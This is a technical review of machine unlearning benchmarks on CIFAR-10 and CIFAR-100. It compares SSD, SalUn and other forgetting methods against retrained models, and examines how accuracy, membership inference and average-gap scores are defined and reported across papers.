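# Machine unlearning benchmarks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: how SSD, SalUn and other forgetting methods compare

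## The forgetting task on CIFAR images

Machine unlearning is the task of removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained machine-learning model. A developer who must remove 500 photographs from the 50,000 used to train an image classifier could train a new network on the rest. Unlearning methods aim for the same result with far less computation by editing the existing network. Two of the most used are selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which shrinks the weights that matter far more to the removed images than to the rest of the data, and saliency unlearning (SalUn), which trains a selected part of the network on wrong labels for those images. Researchers usually compare such methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of very small colour photographs.

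The main motive for machine unlearning is legal. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025) says the field has been interested in a "right to be forgotten" since its inception. In the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Article 17 Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')* obliges an organisation to erase a person's data "without undue delay" on certain grounds, such as when the person withdraws consent. *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates national regulators, sets out six grounds for invoking the right and five exceptions. The EDPB counts erasure among the data-protection rights people exercise most often, and its register of cross-border cases holds more than 500 final decisions on the subject.

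Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, an expert report that the EDPB commissioned but does not necessarily endorse, argues that erasure requires deleting both the data and their influence on the trained model, because models often memorise what they train on. Removing that influence is hard because the weights hold no separate record of an image that could be deleted, nobody knows in detail how one image changed the millions of weights in a deep network, and each training update depends on all the updates before it. *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models*, a commentary on a 2024 EDPB opinion, notes that regulators may order the deletion of unlawfully processed data, and that this may be technically complex for AI models.

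### Original, unlearned and retrained models

*Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 18 methods, defines the problem in terms that most of the literature shares. The training set D is divided into the forget set D_f, whose influence must be removed, and the retain set D_r, which is everything else. The original model is the network trained on all of D, and an unlearning method turns it into the unlearned model. The retrained model starts from fresh random weights and trains only on D_r, so the forget set cannot influence it. The unlearned model should perform on par with the retrained model.

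Training is partly random, which complicates the comparison. The starting weights and the order of the images vary from run to run, so two networks retrained on the same retain set end up with different weights. For this reason Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, compared distributions over many possible runs. Let w be the weights that training produces and S the unlearning procedure. Their condition for forgetting is

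KL( P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | D_r) ) = 0.

Here S₀ is some procedure that does not use the forget set (leaving the weights alone is one option), and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. When the condition holds, someone who inspects the weights cannot tell at better than chance whether the forget set was ever in the training data. Setting every weight to a constant would also satisfy the equation, so the condition is useful only if the network must also stay accurate on the retain set. Golatkar and colleagues also proved that the divergence for anything computed from the weights, including the network's outputs, is no larger than the divergence for the weights themselves. Matching weights therefore guarantee matching outputs, but the converse does not hold.

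Exact unlearning meets this standard by construction. The simplest exact method is full retraining. SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated) training, which Shrishak considers the best-known approach, takes less computation. The developer splits the training set into shards, trains a separate model on each, and answers a deletion request by retraining only the model whose shard held the data. The developer has to plan for this before training begins, and Cadet and colleagues point out that many services now in use were built without such plans.

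Approximate unlearning methods, including SSD and SalUn, change the original model to resemble a retrained one, but do not guarantee that it will. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), who introduced SSD in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, state that neither SSD nor any rival they tested mathematically guarantees that a given sample has been unlearned. Researchers therefore need to check the resemblance by experiment, and the CIFAR benchmarks serve this purpose.

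Not everyone accepts the retrained model as the right standard. Shrishak doubts it because retraining gives a different model each time, and because earlier work had shown that training sets with no images in common can lead to similar weights, so the weights alone cannot show which data a network learned from. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) raises a different difficulty for models trained in several stages. No method can match a retrained model if it ignores the order of those stages and uses only the gradients of the forget set. (The methods in Cadet and colleagues' benchmark are not limited to those gradients, since they may all use the retain set.) By contrast, *Position* (2026), which discusses the word "unlearning" in work on large language models, defends retraining as the definition of the goal even where retraining is impractical, and asks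 researchers who lack a retrained reference to say so and justify a substitute.

The dispute matters less for small image classifiers than for language models, because researchers can retrain a classifier several times without the forgotten data and use the results as a reference.

### The datasets and the network

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made both CIFAR datasets as labelled subsets of the 80 Million Tiny Images collection. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, but in 100 classes, each with 500 training images and 100 test images.

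Every CIFAR-100 image also has a coarse label, one of 20 superclasses of five classes each. "Vehicles 2", for example, contains lawn-mowers, rockets, streetcars, tanks and tractors. Unlearning papers use the name CIFAR-20 for the task of training a network on CIFAR-100 images with only their coarse labels. Removing one class takes away 10% of the training data in CIFAR-10 but only 1% in CIFAR-100, where removing a whole superclass takes away 5%.

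The usual network is ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network with about 11 million weights and shortcut connections that let signals skip some layers. Some papers also use a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Foster and colleagues used one with 85 million weights.

Retraining at this scale takes little computation. On the NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, Foster and colleagues retrained ResNet-18 in 308 seconds for their CIFAR-10 task and in 1,805 seconds, about half an hour, for a CIFAR-100 class. In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) needed 43 minutes to retrain on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the data removed. A research group can therefore train a reference model for every forget set and repeat the whole experiment with different random seeds. Fan and colleagues ran ten trials of their main comparison, and Cadet and colleagues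 used ten initialisations in a study that involved more than 100,000 models. When Fan and colleagues moved on to the larger image generator Stable Diffusion, they left out the retrained reference because it would have taken too much computation.

Retraining a CIFAR classifier takes five minutes, so nobody needs SSD or SalUn to remove data from one. The benchmark is useful because researchers can compare each method's result directly with a model retrained without the forgotten data. Later papers also reuse the datasets, and even the particular classes, of earlier ones so that their results are comparable. The retraining times don't show how far a ranking on 32-pixel images carries over to networks that are impractical to retrain.

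### Three kinds of forget set

In class forgetting, the forget set is every training image of one class, such as all 500 rocket images in CIFAR-100. The nearest practical case is a face-recognition system in which each person is a class, so one person's deletion request requires removing a whole class.

Subclass forgetting removes a recognisable group from a class and keeps the rest of the class. The standard example is again rockets, but in CIFAR-20, where they are labelled only as "vehicles 2", a label the network continues to learn from images of lawn-mowers, streetcars, tanks and tractors.

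Random-sample forgetting removes images chosen at random from all classes, which is closer to what a company would face if unrelated users asked for deletion one by one. Foster and colleagues removed 100 CIFAR-10 images this way. Fan and colleagues removed 10% of the training set, which has become a common setting, and also tried 50%.

A retrained model behaves very differently in the three tasks. These are the accuracies on the forget set that Foster and colleagues measured with ResNet-18, before unlearning and after retraining:

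| Task | Forget set | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Rocket, CIFAR-100 | 80.90% | 0.00% |
| Class | All of "vehicles 2", CIFAR-20 | 80.41% | 0.00% |
| Subclass | Rocket, CIFAR-20 | 79.34% | 10.74% |
| Subclass | Sea, CIFAR-20 | 96.27% | 91.47% |
| Random sample | 100 images, CIFAR-10 | 95.30% | 94.10% |

The zeros are nearly inevitable. When no training image has the label "rocket", the network is penalized for giving that label any probability. It learns not to predict "rocket", so it gets every rocket image wrong.

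Its errors follow a pattern, however. In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) found that a ResNet-18 trained on every CIFAR-10 class except automobile classifies most automobiles as trucks. To measure this, they fitted a simple classifier that uses the network's "truck" score to separate test images of trucks from those of the other retained classes. This classifier labelled 90% of the automobile test images as trucks.

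The two subclass rows differ because the remaining classes resemble the missing one to different degrees. "Sea" shares the superclass of large natural outdoor scenes with cloud, forest, mountain and plain, and a network trained on those four can assign sea images to the correct superclass more than 90% of the time. Training on tractors and tanks helps much less with classifying rockets.

This effect is strongest when the forget set is a random sample. Removing 100 random images from CIFAR-10 leaves thousands of similar ones in every class. The retrained model has not seen the removed images, but they come from the same source as the test set, so it should be about as accurate on them as on the test set. The results of Fan and colleagues fit this closely. With 10% of the data removed, their retrained ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 94.76% on the forget set (an error rate of 5.24%) and 94.26%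 on the test set. With half the data removed, the accuracies were 92.09% and 91.72%.

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) searched for pairs of images in which the presence of one in the training set strongly affects the prediction for the other, and found that in most cases the two look alike. A removed image should therefore stay easy to classify if many similar images remain in the retain set, and the few per cent of removed images that a retrained model misclassifies are probably in large part unusual ones.

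### Why zero is the wrong target

Low accuracy on the forget set does not by itself show thorough forgetting. When the forget set is a whole class, retraining without it does give zero accuracy on that class, but zero is also very easy to reach without retraining. Golatkar and colleagues tested a baseline they named "hiding", which deletes only the removed class's row from the network's final layer. Error on the class rises to 100%, but all the earlier layers retain what they learned.

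Zero accuracy on the forget set is the wrong target when forgetting random samples. In a CIFAR-10 experiment by the same group, the forget set was 100 images from a single class, and a network retrained without them misclassified 19.3% of them. A method that raised the error to 100% would not have matched a network that had never seen those images.

Accuracy also shows very little about forgetting when the forgotten images are a random sample. In the experiment by Foster and colleagues, the original and retrained models differ in accuracy by 1.2 points, with a standard deviation of about two points on each. A method that did nothing would match the retrained model's accuracy to within the noise. Papers on random-sample forgetting therefore rely heavily on membership inference attacks, which are attempts to infer from a model's outputs whether an image was in its training data.

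A method over-forgets when it makes the network perform worse on the forget set than a retrained model would, which can reveal which images were meant to be forgotten. Golatkar and colleagues called this the "Streisand effect", after the way trying to suppress something can draw attention to it. They demonstrated it with random labelling, in which the network trains further on the forget set with randomly drawn labels. The original model was very confident about those images, and a retrained model was somewhat less so. After random labelling, the network's uncertainty on them clustered around the level of random guessing, a pattern that no normally trained network would show on ordinary photographs. They judged that the procedure could reveal more about the forgotten images than the original model had.

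Foster and colleagues borrow an example from earlier work, in which a classifier recognises other aircraft but calls a Boeing a mushroom. That error is too large to be an ordinary mistake. Their own measurements include similar failures. On the 100 random CIFAR-10 images, a relabelling method called amnesiac unlearning left the network at 59.04% accuracy, compared with 94.10% for the retrained model. On the seascapes it reached 46.78% against the retrained model's 91.47%, and with the vision transformer the gap grew to 21.42% against 95.12%. Amnesiac unlearning had lower accuracy than SSD in all of these tests, but the goal is to match the retrained model, and by that measure it did much worse.

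An outsider may not need the retrained model to detect unlearning. Shrishak points to research in which someone who can query a network before and after unlearning works out which data the operator removed. Class forgetting can be detected more subtly, because a network can have the correct zero accuracy on the forgotten class and still misclassify that class's images differently from a network that never saw them. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues ran their truck test on a network that had unlearned automobiles through random labelling, it classified only 35% of the automobiles as trucks, whereas a network that had never seen an automobile would have classified about 90% as trucks.

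## How forgetting is scored

Researchers compare an unlearned classifier with a retrained one by their accuracy on the forget set, their accuracy on other images, and the result of a membership inference attack (MIA). The names of these scores are fairly standard, but their definitions vary between papers. For example, the same good result can appear as an MIA score close to 0% in one paper and close to 100% in another.

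### Accuracy and run time

Many papers follow the scheme of Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, who found that earlier work had judged methods on different aspects and put five scores together. One is run time and one is an attack score. The other three are accuracies:

- Unlearning accuracy (UA) is 100% minus the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set.
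- Retain accuracy (RA) is its accuracy on the retain set.
- Test accuracy (TA) is its accuracy on the test set.

"Unlearning accuracy" is a confusing name because the score is an error rate, and the name suggests that higher is always better. Jia and colleagues judge it, like the other scores, by how close it is to the retrained model's value.

Papers on class forgetting differ in whether they count test images from the forgotten class. Jia and colleagues leave them out, while *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025), a benchmark of 23 methods, includes them. The ResNet-18 in *MUBox* had a test accuracy of 93.24% on CIFAR-10, which fell to 84.15% when the model was retrained without one class. Fan and colleagues report 92.47% for a retrained model in the same task. Almost all of this difference comes from counting the forgotten class. A model that gets every image of that class wrong and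 scores 84.15% over ten classes is right 93.5% of the time on the other nine.

It is harder to tell which data split the SSD accuracies come from. Foster and colleagues report accuracy on the "retain" and "forget" sets, with no separate test column. Their original CIFAR-100 model has a retain accuracy of 76.27%, which is low for images a network has trained on. When Jia and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 without one class, it scored 99.97% on the retained training images and 73.74% on the test images. On CIFAR-10, the retrained model of Foster and colleagues scores 91.45% on the retain set and 94.10% on 100 images it never trained on, though a model would normally score higher on its training images. Their retain accuracies, and their forget accuracies in class forgetting, were therefore probably measured on held-out images. If so, comparing the retain columns of the SSD and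 SalUn papers means comparing test accuracy with training accuracy.

Papers also differ in how they report run time, and in whether a higher or lower number is better. Fan and colleagues report that SalUn takes 2.66 minutes and retraining takes 43.29. Li and colleagues divide a method's time by the retraining time, so lower is better, and SalUn would score 0.06 on these figures. Cadet and colleagues divide the retraining time by the method's time, so higher is better, and SalUn would score about 16.

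### The basic membership inference attack

Networks tend to be more confident about images they trained on than about new ones, and the basic attack exploits this difference. Jia and colleagues run it on the unlearned model as follows:

1. Draw equal numbers of images from the retain set, which the model has seen, and from the test set, which it has not.
2. Run these images through the model and record how confident it is in its prediction for each.
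3. Fit a simple classifier that predicts from the recorded confidence whether the model has seen an image.
4. Apply this classifier to the forget set and count how many images it labels as unseen.

The score is the fraction of the forget set labelled as unseen, or the non-member rate. Jia and colleagues call it "MIA-Efficacy" and write it as TN/|D_f|, where TN is the number of true negatives and |D_f| is the size of the forget set.

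In class forgetting, a model retrained without the forget set scores 100%, meaning that the attack labels every removed image as unseen. The model has learned never to predict the missing class, so its confidence in the correct label is far lower for these images than for any in the retain set. When Fan and colleagues removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10 instead, their retrained model scored only 12.88%. The attack labelled the other 87% of the removed images as training data, although the model had never seen them. This happens because most CIFAR-10 images are easy, and a network is about as confident on an easy new image as on one it was trained on.

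The rate is therefore useful only in comparison with the retrained model's. Jia and colleagues write that a higher rate implies less remaining information about the forget set, and Li and colleagues also expect effective unlearning to raise the rate. That is reasonable only up to the retrained model's level. In the same experiment by Fan and colleagues, random labelling reached 37.36%, the highest rate in the table. Because this is almost three times the rate for retraining, it is better understood as over-forgetting than as the best result.

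The result also depends on which property of the output the attacker records. Li and colleagues tried five: whether the prediction is correct, the confidence in the correct class, the entropy of the output (how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes), a modified entropy that accounts for the true label, and the whole vector of class probabilities. The table gives non-member rates after they removed 1,000 random images from CIFAR-10. The Bad Teacher method trains the network to imitate a randomly initialised one on the forget set.

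| Model | Correctness | Confidence | Entropy | Modified entropy | Probability vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00% | 0.40% | 1.90% | 11.90% | 0.10% |
| Retrained | 9.90% | 19.00% | 23.50% | 31.40% | 26.60% |
| SalUn | 1.40% | 15.00% | 17.70% | 40.80% | 7.70% |
| Bad Teacher | 1.30% | 11.20% | 22.70% | 30.10% | 10.90% |

SalUn is closer than Bad Teacher to the retrained model on confidence (4.0 points away versus 7.8), but Bad Teacher is closer on entropy (0.8 points versus 5.8). The correctness column gives no information beyond UA, since the retrained model classified 90.10% of the forget set correctly and the attack labelled the remaining 9.90% as unseen.

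Some of these attacks fail on other forget sets. When Li and colleagues drew all 1,000 images in the forget set from a single class, the attacks based on modified entropy and on the probability vector labelled every image as unseen by the original model, even though it had trained on them all. They concluded that neither attack should count in that task. Running an attack on the original model first is an easy way to catch this failure. If the attack can't identify the forget set as training data before unlearning, its result afterwards isn't evidence that the model has forgotten those images.

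### Two opposite meanings of "MIA"

Foster and colleagues also use a logistic regression attack, taken from the paper that introduced Bad Teacher, but they report the member rate, the share of the forget set that the attack labels as training data. It equals 100% minus the non-member rate. For the rocket class of CIFAR-100, the member rate was 93.40% before unlearning and 1.04% after retraining. The table shows results from the two papers on both scales.

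| Source | Forget set | Model | Printed "MIA" | Member rate | Non-member rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues | Rocket, CIFAR-100 | Original | 93.40% | 93.40% | 6.60% |
| Foster and colleagues | Rocket, CIFAR-100 | Retrained | 1.04% | 1.04% | 98.96% |
| Foster and colleagues | Rocket, CIFAR-100 | SSD | 2.20% | 2.20% | 97.80% |
| Foster and colleagues | 100 random images, CIFAR-10 | Original | 75.78% | 75.78% | 24.22% |
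| Foster and colleagues | 100 random images, CIFAR-10 | Retrained | 74.22% | 74.22% | 25.78% |
| Fan and colleagues | One class, CIFAR-10 | Retrained | 100.00% | 0.00% | 100.00% |
| Fan and colleagues | Random 10%, CIFAR-10 | Retrained | 12.88% | 87.12% | 12.88% |
| Fan and colleagues | Random 10%, CIFAR-10 | SalUn | 14.39% | 85.61% | 14.39% |

Once the scores are converted to the same scale, the attack in both papers labels nearly all of the forgotten class as unseen after retraining. The results for forgetting random samples are still not directly comparable, because the networks and forget sets differ, and the attacks may too. Each paper's scores are meaningful only when compared with those of its own retrained model.

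Foster and colleagues define good unlearning as matching the retrained model's attack score, though they add that researchers have not agreed on what a good score is. Their attack clearly detects the removal of a class, but for their 100 random images it helps little more than accuracy did, because the original and retrained models' scores are only 1.56 points apart.

### The average gap

With four percentages per method, a table rarely has a clear winner. Fan and colleagues warn against relying on any one of them. Their example is ℓ1-sparse, a method from Jia and colleagues that pushes many weights towards zero during unlearning. On UA alone it looks like the strongest of the older methods, but it gives up accuracy on the retain and test sets. They therefore take the absolute difference from the retrained model on each score and average the four:

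average gap = ( |ΔUA| + |ΔRA| + |ΔTA| + |ΔMIA| ) / 4.

With 10% of CIFAR-10 removed, SalUn has an average gap of (2.39 + 0.38 + 0.33 + 1.51) / 4 = 1.15 points, the smallest of nine methods. Random labelling has the largest, at (2.37 + 0.33 + 1.43 + 24.47) / 4 = 7.15 points. Nearly all of the difference comes from the attack score, the last term in each sum. The table repeats the calculation with only the three accuracy scores. SalUn-soft is a variant of SalUn that penalises changes to the weights instead of fixing in advance which weights may change.

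| Method | Average gap | Rank | Gap without the attack | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 1.15 | 1 | 1.03 | 2 |
| SalUn-soft | 2.19 | 2 | 0.72 | 1 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 2.26 | 3 | 2.00 | 7 |
| Boundary shrink (shifts decision boundaries) | 2.67 | 4 | 2.25 | 9 |
| Boundary expanding (shifts decision boundaries) | 2.76 | 5 | 1.88 | 6 |
| Fine-tuning (trains further on the retain set) | 3.78 | 6 | 1.64 | 4 |
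| Influence unlearning (estimates the effect of removing images) | 4.06 | 7 | 2.01 | 8 |
| Gradient ascent (reverses training on the forget set) | 4.12 | 8 | 1.77 | 5 |
| Random labelling | 7.15 | 9 | 1.38 | 3 |

Without the attack, SalUn-soft overtakes SalUn, random labelling climbs from last to third, and boundary shrink drops from fourth to last. Leaving out the attack has a larger effect when half of the training set is removed. Random labelling then moves from sixth to first, with a gap of 1.32 points, and SalUn falls from first to third, with a gap of 2.77 points.

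The membership inference attack is still worth including in the score. Fine-tuning hardly changed how the network handled the forget set, with a UA of 0.63% against the retrained model's 5.24%. Yet it ranks fourth on accuracy alone, because it did almost no damage to performance on other data. Random labelling also deserves a penalty for its 37.36% non-member rate, but the size of that penalty is doubtful because it results from taking a plain average.

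A plain average gives a percentage point the same weight in every column, but the gaps range much more widely in some columns than in others. Across the nine methods in the table, the RA gaps run from 0.12 to 2.26 points and the TA gaps from 0.20 to 2.67, while the attack gaps run from 1.51 to 24.47. The attack gap is the largest of the four for every method except SalUn, and it makes up 86% of random labelling's total. The attack's greater influence on the average is a by-product of the units, not a judgement that membership leakage matters more than test accuracy.

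The average also doesn't show the direction of an error. SalUn and random labelling have almost identical UA gaps, 2.39 and 2.37 points, but SalUn misclassified too few of the removed images (2.85%), while random labelling over-forgot by misclassifying too many (7.61%).

UA and the attack also overlap, since both are calculated from the model's outputs on the forget set. A correctness attack would give the same number as UA, so that number would be counted twice. Each score is also a total over many images, so a method could match the retrained model's 5.24% error rate while misclassifying an entirely different set of images.

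The choice of attack can change which method scores better. In the experiment by Li and colleagues with 1,000 random images, SalUn's average gap works out at 3.20 points with the confidence attack, and Bad Teacher's at 4.23. With the entropy attack on the same networks, SalUn's gap is 3.65 and Bad Teacher's is 2.48. An average gap is hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the four scores behind it and which output the attack used.

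### Retention deviation and indiscernibility

Cadet and colleagues keep accuracy and the attack apart. Their accuracy score, retention deviation, divides each of the unlearned model's accuracies by the retrained model's and adds up the distances from 1:

RetDev = |RA_u/RA_r − 1| + |FA_u/FA_r − 1| + |TA_u/TA_r − 1|.

FA is accuracy on the forget set, and the subscripts u and r stand for the unlearned and retrained models. An unlearned model whose accuracies match the retrained model's scores 0. On CIFAR-100 with a random 10% removed, the original model's three ratios are 0.98, 1.81 and 1.02, so its score is 0.02 + 0.81 + 0.02 = 0.85. Almost all of this comes from the forget set, where the original model is 98% accurate and the retrained model 55%. SalUn's ratios are 0.98, 0.91 and 0.93, for a score of 0.18.

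Because the differences are relative, the same gap in accuracy counts for more when the retrained model's accuracy is low. A five-point gap in forget-set accuracy adds about 0.09 when the retrained model scores 55%, but about 0.05 when it scores 95%. The formula is undefined for class forgetting because it divides by the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set, which is zero. Cadet and colleagues did not face this problem because they studied only random-sample forgetting.

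Their attack score starts from a different comparison. Instead of learning the difference between retained and test images and then applying it to the forget set, they train the attack to separate the forget set from held-out images directly. They compute the model's loss on every image in both groups, trim the groups to equal size, and fit logistic regression classifiers to the losses. Ten-fold cross-validation, in which each classifier predicts only for images left out of its own training, gives an average accuracy a. They then define

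indiscernibility = 1 − |2a − 1|.

An attack that does no better than chance has a = 0.5 and gives an indiscernibility of 1. An attack that is always right gives 0, and so does one that is always wrong, because an attacker could reverse its answers. For the original CIFAR-100 model, a = 0.73 and the formula gives 0.54, which differs from the published 0.53 because of rounding. For the retrained model, a = 0.49 and the published indiscernibility is 0.99.

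This score has a fixed target, so a researcher can calculate it without a retrained model, which would help with networks too large to retrain. In *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026) also argue that a network should treat forgotten images like unseen ones. Their method steers the network's outputs on the forget set towards its average output on held-out images from the same classes.

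The score also depends on whether the forget set and the held-out images contain the same mixture of classes. Random forget sets do match the held-out images in this way, so a retrained model should treat the two alike. If the forget set were every rocket and the held-out images were mostly other things, a correctly retrained model would have high losses on the rockets and low losses on the held-out images, and its indiscernibility would be close to 0.

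A method can also score high on indiscernibility by damaging the network. Masked small gradients, for example, resets the weights with the smallest gradients and then trains on the retain set. In Cadet and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, it has an indiscernibility of 1.00, but its accuracy is 38% on both the forget and test sets, against 55% on both for the retrained model. The attack can't distinguish forgotten from unseen images because the network has become equally bad at classifying both. The damage shows in the method's retention deviation of 0.71. Cadet and colleagues therefore read the two scores together, and they test the methods that withstand this attack with U-LiRA, an attack that takes more compute and builds a separate decision rule for each image.

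The distance between an unlearned model's weights and those of the retrained model is a poor measure of forgetting in practice. Li and colleagues computed a normalised version of this distance after removing 1,000 images from one class. SSD and a method based on second-order gradients both scored 0.0208, although the SSD model classified none of the removed images correctly and the other model classified all of them correctly.

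## Fine-tuning, relabelling and teacher-based methods

Most of the methods compared with SSD and SalUn continue to train the original model. They differ in which images they use and in the outputs they train the network to produce. In the formulas below, w stands for the weights, which start at the original model's values w_o, and L_r(w) and L_f(w) are the average cross-entropy losses on the retain set and the forget set. Cross-entropy is low when the network gives a high probability to the correct label.

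### Further training on the retain set

Fine-tuning lowers L_r(w) for a few more epochs (passes through the data) without using the forget set. Jia and colleagues explain that it relies on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while it trains on something new. But the original model has already trained on the retain set and usually classifies nearly all of it correctly, so the gradients that update the weights are small.

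Fine-tuning tends to forget too little. In *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning* (2021), Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The model still classified 24.55% of the omitted class correctly, compared with 81.01% before fine-tuning and 0% for a retrained model. When they left out seven classes, accuracy on those seven did not fall.

Fine-tuning can forget more with a higher learning rate, meaning larger steps. *Boundary Unlearning* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) used a higher rate on All-CNN, a small convolutional network, and accuracy on the forgotten class fell to 0.22%. The paper's membership attack still had a fairly high success rate, so the low accuracy overstated the forgetting. Cadet and colleagues nevertheless found fine-tuning reliable after searching for good settings, which suggests that part of its poor reputation comes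 from settings that change the model too little.

Two variants freeze the earlier layers and change only the last few. Catastrophic forgetting-k (CF-k) fine-tunes those last layers, while exact unlearning-k (EU-k) retrains them from scratch. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) reports that CF-k forgets as poorly as fine-tuning and that EU-k forgets more reliably. Despite its name, EU-k is not exact, because the frozen layers were trained on the forget set.

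ℓ1-sparse unlearning adds a penalty to fine-tuning and minimises

L_r(w) + λ‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight already is. A weight that helps with the retain set stays large, because shrinking it would raise L_r. A weight that mattered only for the forgotten images shrinks. If λ is too large, the penalty also erodes weights that the network needs, which would explain why ℓ1-sparse loses accuracy on the retain and test sets.

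Jia and colleagues came to this method through pruning, which sets a network's least important weights to zero. They considered a network that unlearns a single image by gradient ascent (training in reverse) and bounded the distance between its weights and the retrained ones. The bound is of the order

η² t ‖m ⊙ (w_t − w_0)‖₂ σ(m).

Here η is the learning rate, t is the number of training steps, and w_t − w_0 is how far the weights moved during training. The mask m is 0 for pruned weights and 1 for the others, and σ(m) measures the steepest curvature of the loss among the weights that remain. Pruning more weights cannot increase either of the factors that contain m, so a sparser network has a tighter bound. This motivates ℓ1-sparse but doesn't prove that it works, since the bound covers one image and a different unlearning method. Jia and colleagues' experiments are better evidence. When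 they removed one CIFAR-10 class at a time, fine-tuning forgot much more thoroughly on networks with over 90% of their weights pruned, although accuracy on other images began to fall at 99% pruning.

Papers use "ℓ1-sparse" for different procedures. Li and colleagues describe it as pruning followed by fine-tuning with an ℓ1 penalty. Jia and colleagues treat pruning first and adding the penalty as separate options. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) uses only the penalty.

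### Reversing training on the forget set

Gradient ascent needs only the forget set. Ordinary training moves the weights against the gradient to lower the loss, and gradient ascent moves them along it:

w ← w + η ∇L_f(w).

Gradient ascent is very fast. Jia and colleagues measured its run time at 2% of retraining, compared with 6% for fine-tuning. But it has no natural stopping point, because the cross-entropy loss it increases has no upper limit. It can also reduce accuracy on other images, because it changes weights that help classify them too. When Tarun and colleagues used it to remove four CIFAR-10 classes from All-CNN, accuracy on the other six fell from 87.06% to 22.00%.

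The forgetting can also be easy to reverse. After gradient ascent on two classes, a ResNet-18 in the same study had 0.05% accuracy on them. Tarun and colleagues then trained it on 500 random training images per epoch, and it regained its original accuracy on the two classes in seven epochs, while a retrained model needed more than 100.

NegGrad+, short for "negative gradient plus", adds ordinary training on the retain set. It minimises

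L_r(w) − β L_f(w),

where β balances the two aims. The retain term repairs damage as it occurs, at the price of needing the retain set. Kurmanji and colleagues proposed NegGrad+ as a stronger baseline than plain gradient ascent, and Cadet and colleagues, who found gradient ascent consistently poor, recommend the same replacement. The second term still has no limit, so the result depends on β and on when training stops.

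Influence unlearning replaces the training loop with one calculated step. It estimates how the trained weights would have differed if the forget set had carried no weight in the loss. Original training gives each of the N images a share of 1/N. Retraining gives the forgotten images a share of 0 and each of the N_r retained images a share of 1/N_r. If s_i is the new share of image i and ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of its loss, the formula of Jia and colleagues becomes

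w_u ≈ w_o + H⁻¹ Σ_i (1/N − s_i) ∇ℓ_i(w_o).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the training loss. If the original model is exactly at a minimum of that loss, the gradients of all the images add up to zero, and the formula simplifies to

w_u ≈ w_o + (1/N_r) H⁻¹ Σ_{i in D_f} ∇ℓ_i(w_o).

This is a single gradient ascent step rescaled by H⁻¹. Unlike plain gradient ascent, the rescaled step avoids moving the weights far in directions where the training loss rises steeply.

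For ResNet-18, H would have about 11 million rows and as many columns, so Jia and colleagues use an approximation, WoodFisher, that needs only first derivatives. Their method took 8% as long as retraining, compared with 90% for Fisher forgetting, which adds noise to the weights. Influence unlearning extrapolates from the original weights, so it should work best when the forget set is tiny, and removing a tenth of CIFAR-10 is a large change. Fan and colleagues found that its unlearning accuracy in this case varied widely with a regularisation setting in the approximation.

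### Relabelling the forget set

Basic random labelling trains the model on only the forget set, with a random label for each image. Cadet and colleagues tested a version called successive random labels, which also trains on the retain set and draws new labels for the forget set at every epoch. It draws from all the classes, so on CIFAR-10 about one in ten of these labels is correct by chance.

Random relabelling tends to over-forget because, when an image's label changes at random from epoch to epoch, the network gets the lowest average loss by spreading its probability evenly over all the classes. Golatkar and colleagues observed a nearly even spread in the experiment described earlier. Chen and colleagues add that random labels also disturb the retained classes, because they push the boundaries between classes in arbitrary directions. In their class-forgetting test on CIFAR-10, random relabelling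 lowered All-CNN's accuracy on test images of the nine retained classes from 84.83% to 81.81%, whereas retraining raised it to 85.74%.

The name "amnesiac unlearning" covers two procedures, and Kurmanji and colleagues trace both to the same paper. One is random relabelling followed by a small number of updates. Foster and colleagues tested this version, as did Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?* The other requires the developer to record, during the original training, how each batch of images changed the weights. Unlearning then subtracts the changes from every batch that contained a forgotten image:

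w_u = w_o − Σ_{b in B_f} Δw_b,

where B_f is the set of those batches and Δw_b is the change that batch b made.

The subtraction is inexact because every later update depended on the weights that the subtracted updates had produced, and those later updates stay in place. It would also undo nearly all of the training if a tenth of the training set had to be forgotten and the developer had shuffled the images into batches of 64, because about 99.9% of the batches would contain at least one forgotten image. Chen and colleagues tested a version that saved the updates from several batches and repaired the network after subtracting them. Accuracy fell to 0% on the forgotten class and from 99.97% to 95.79% on the retained training images. Saving the updates doubled the original training time. An "amnesiac" score is hard to interpret without knowing which procedure produced it.

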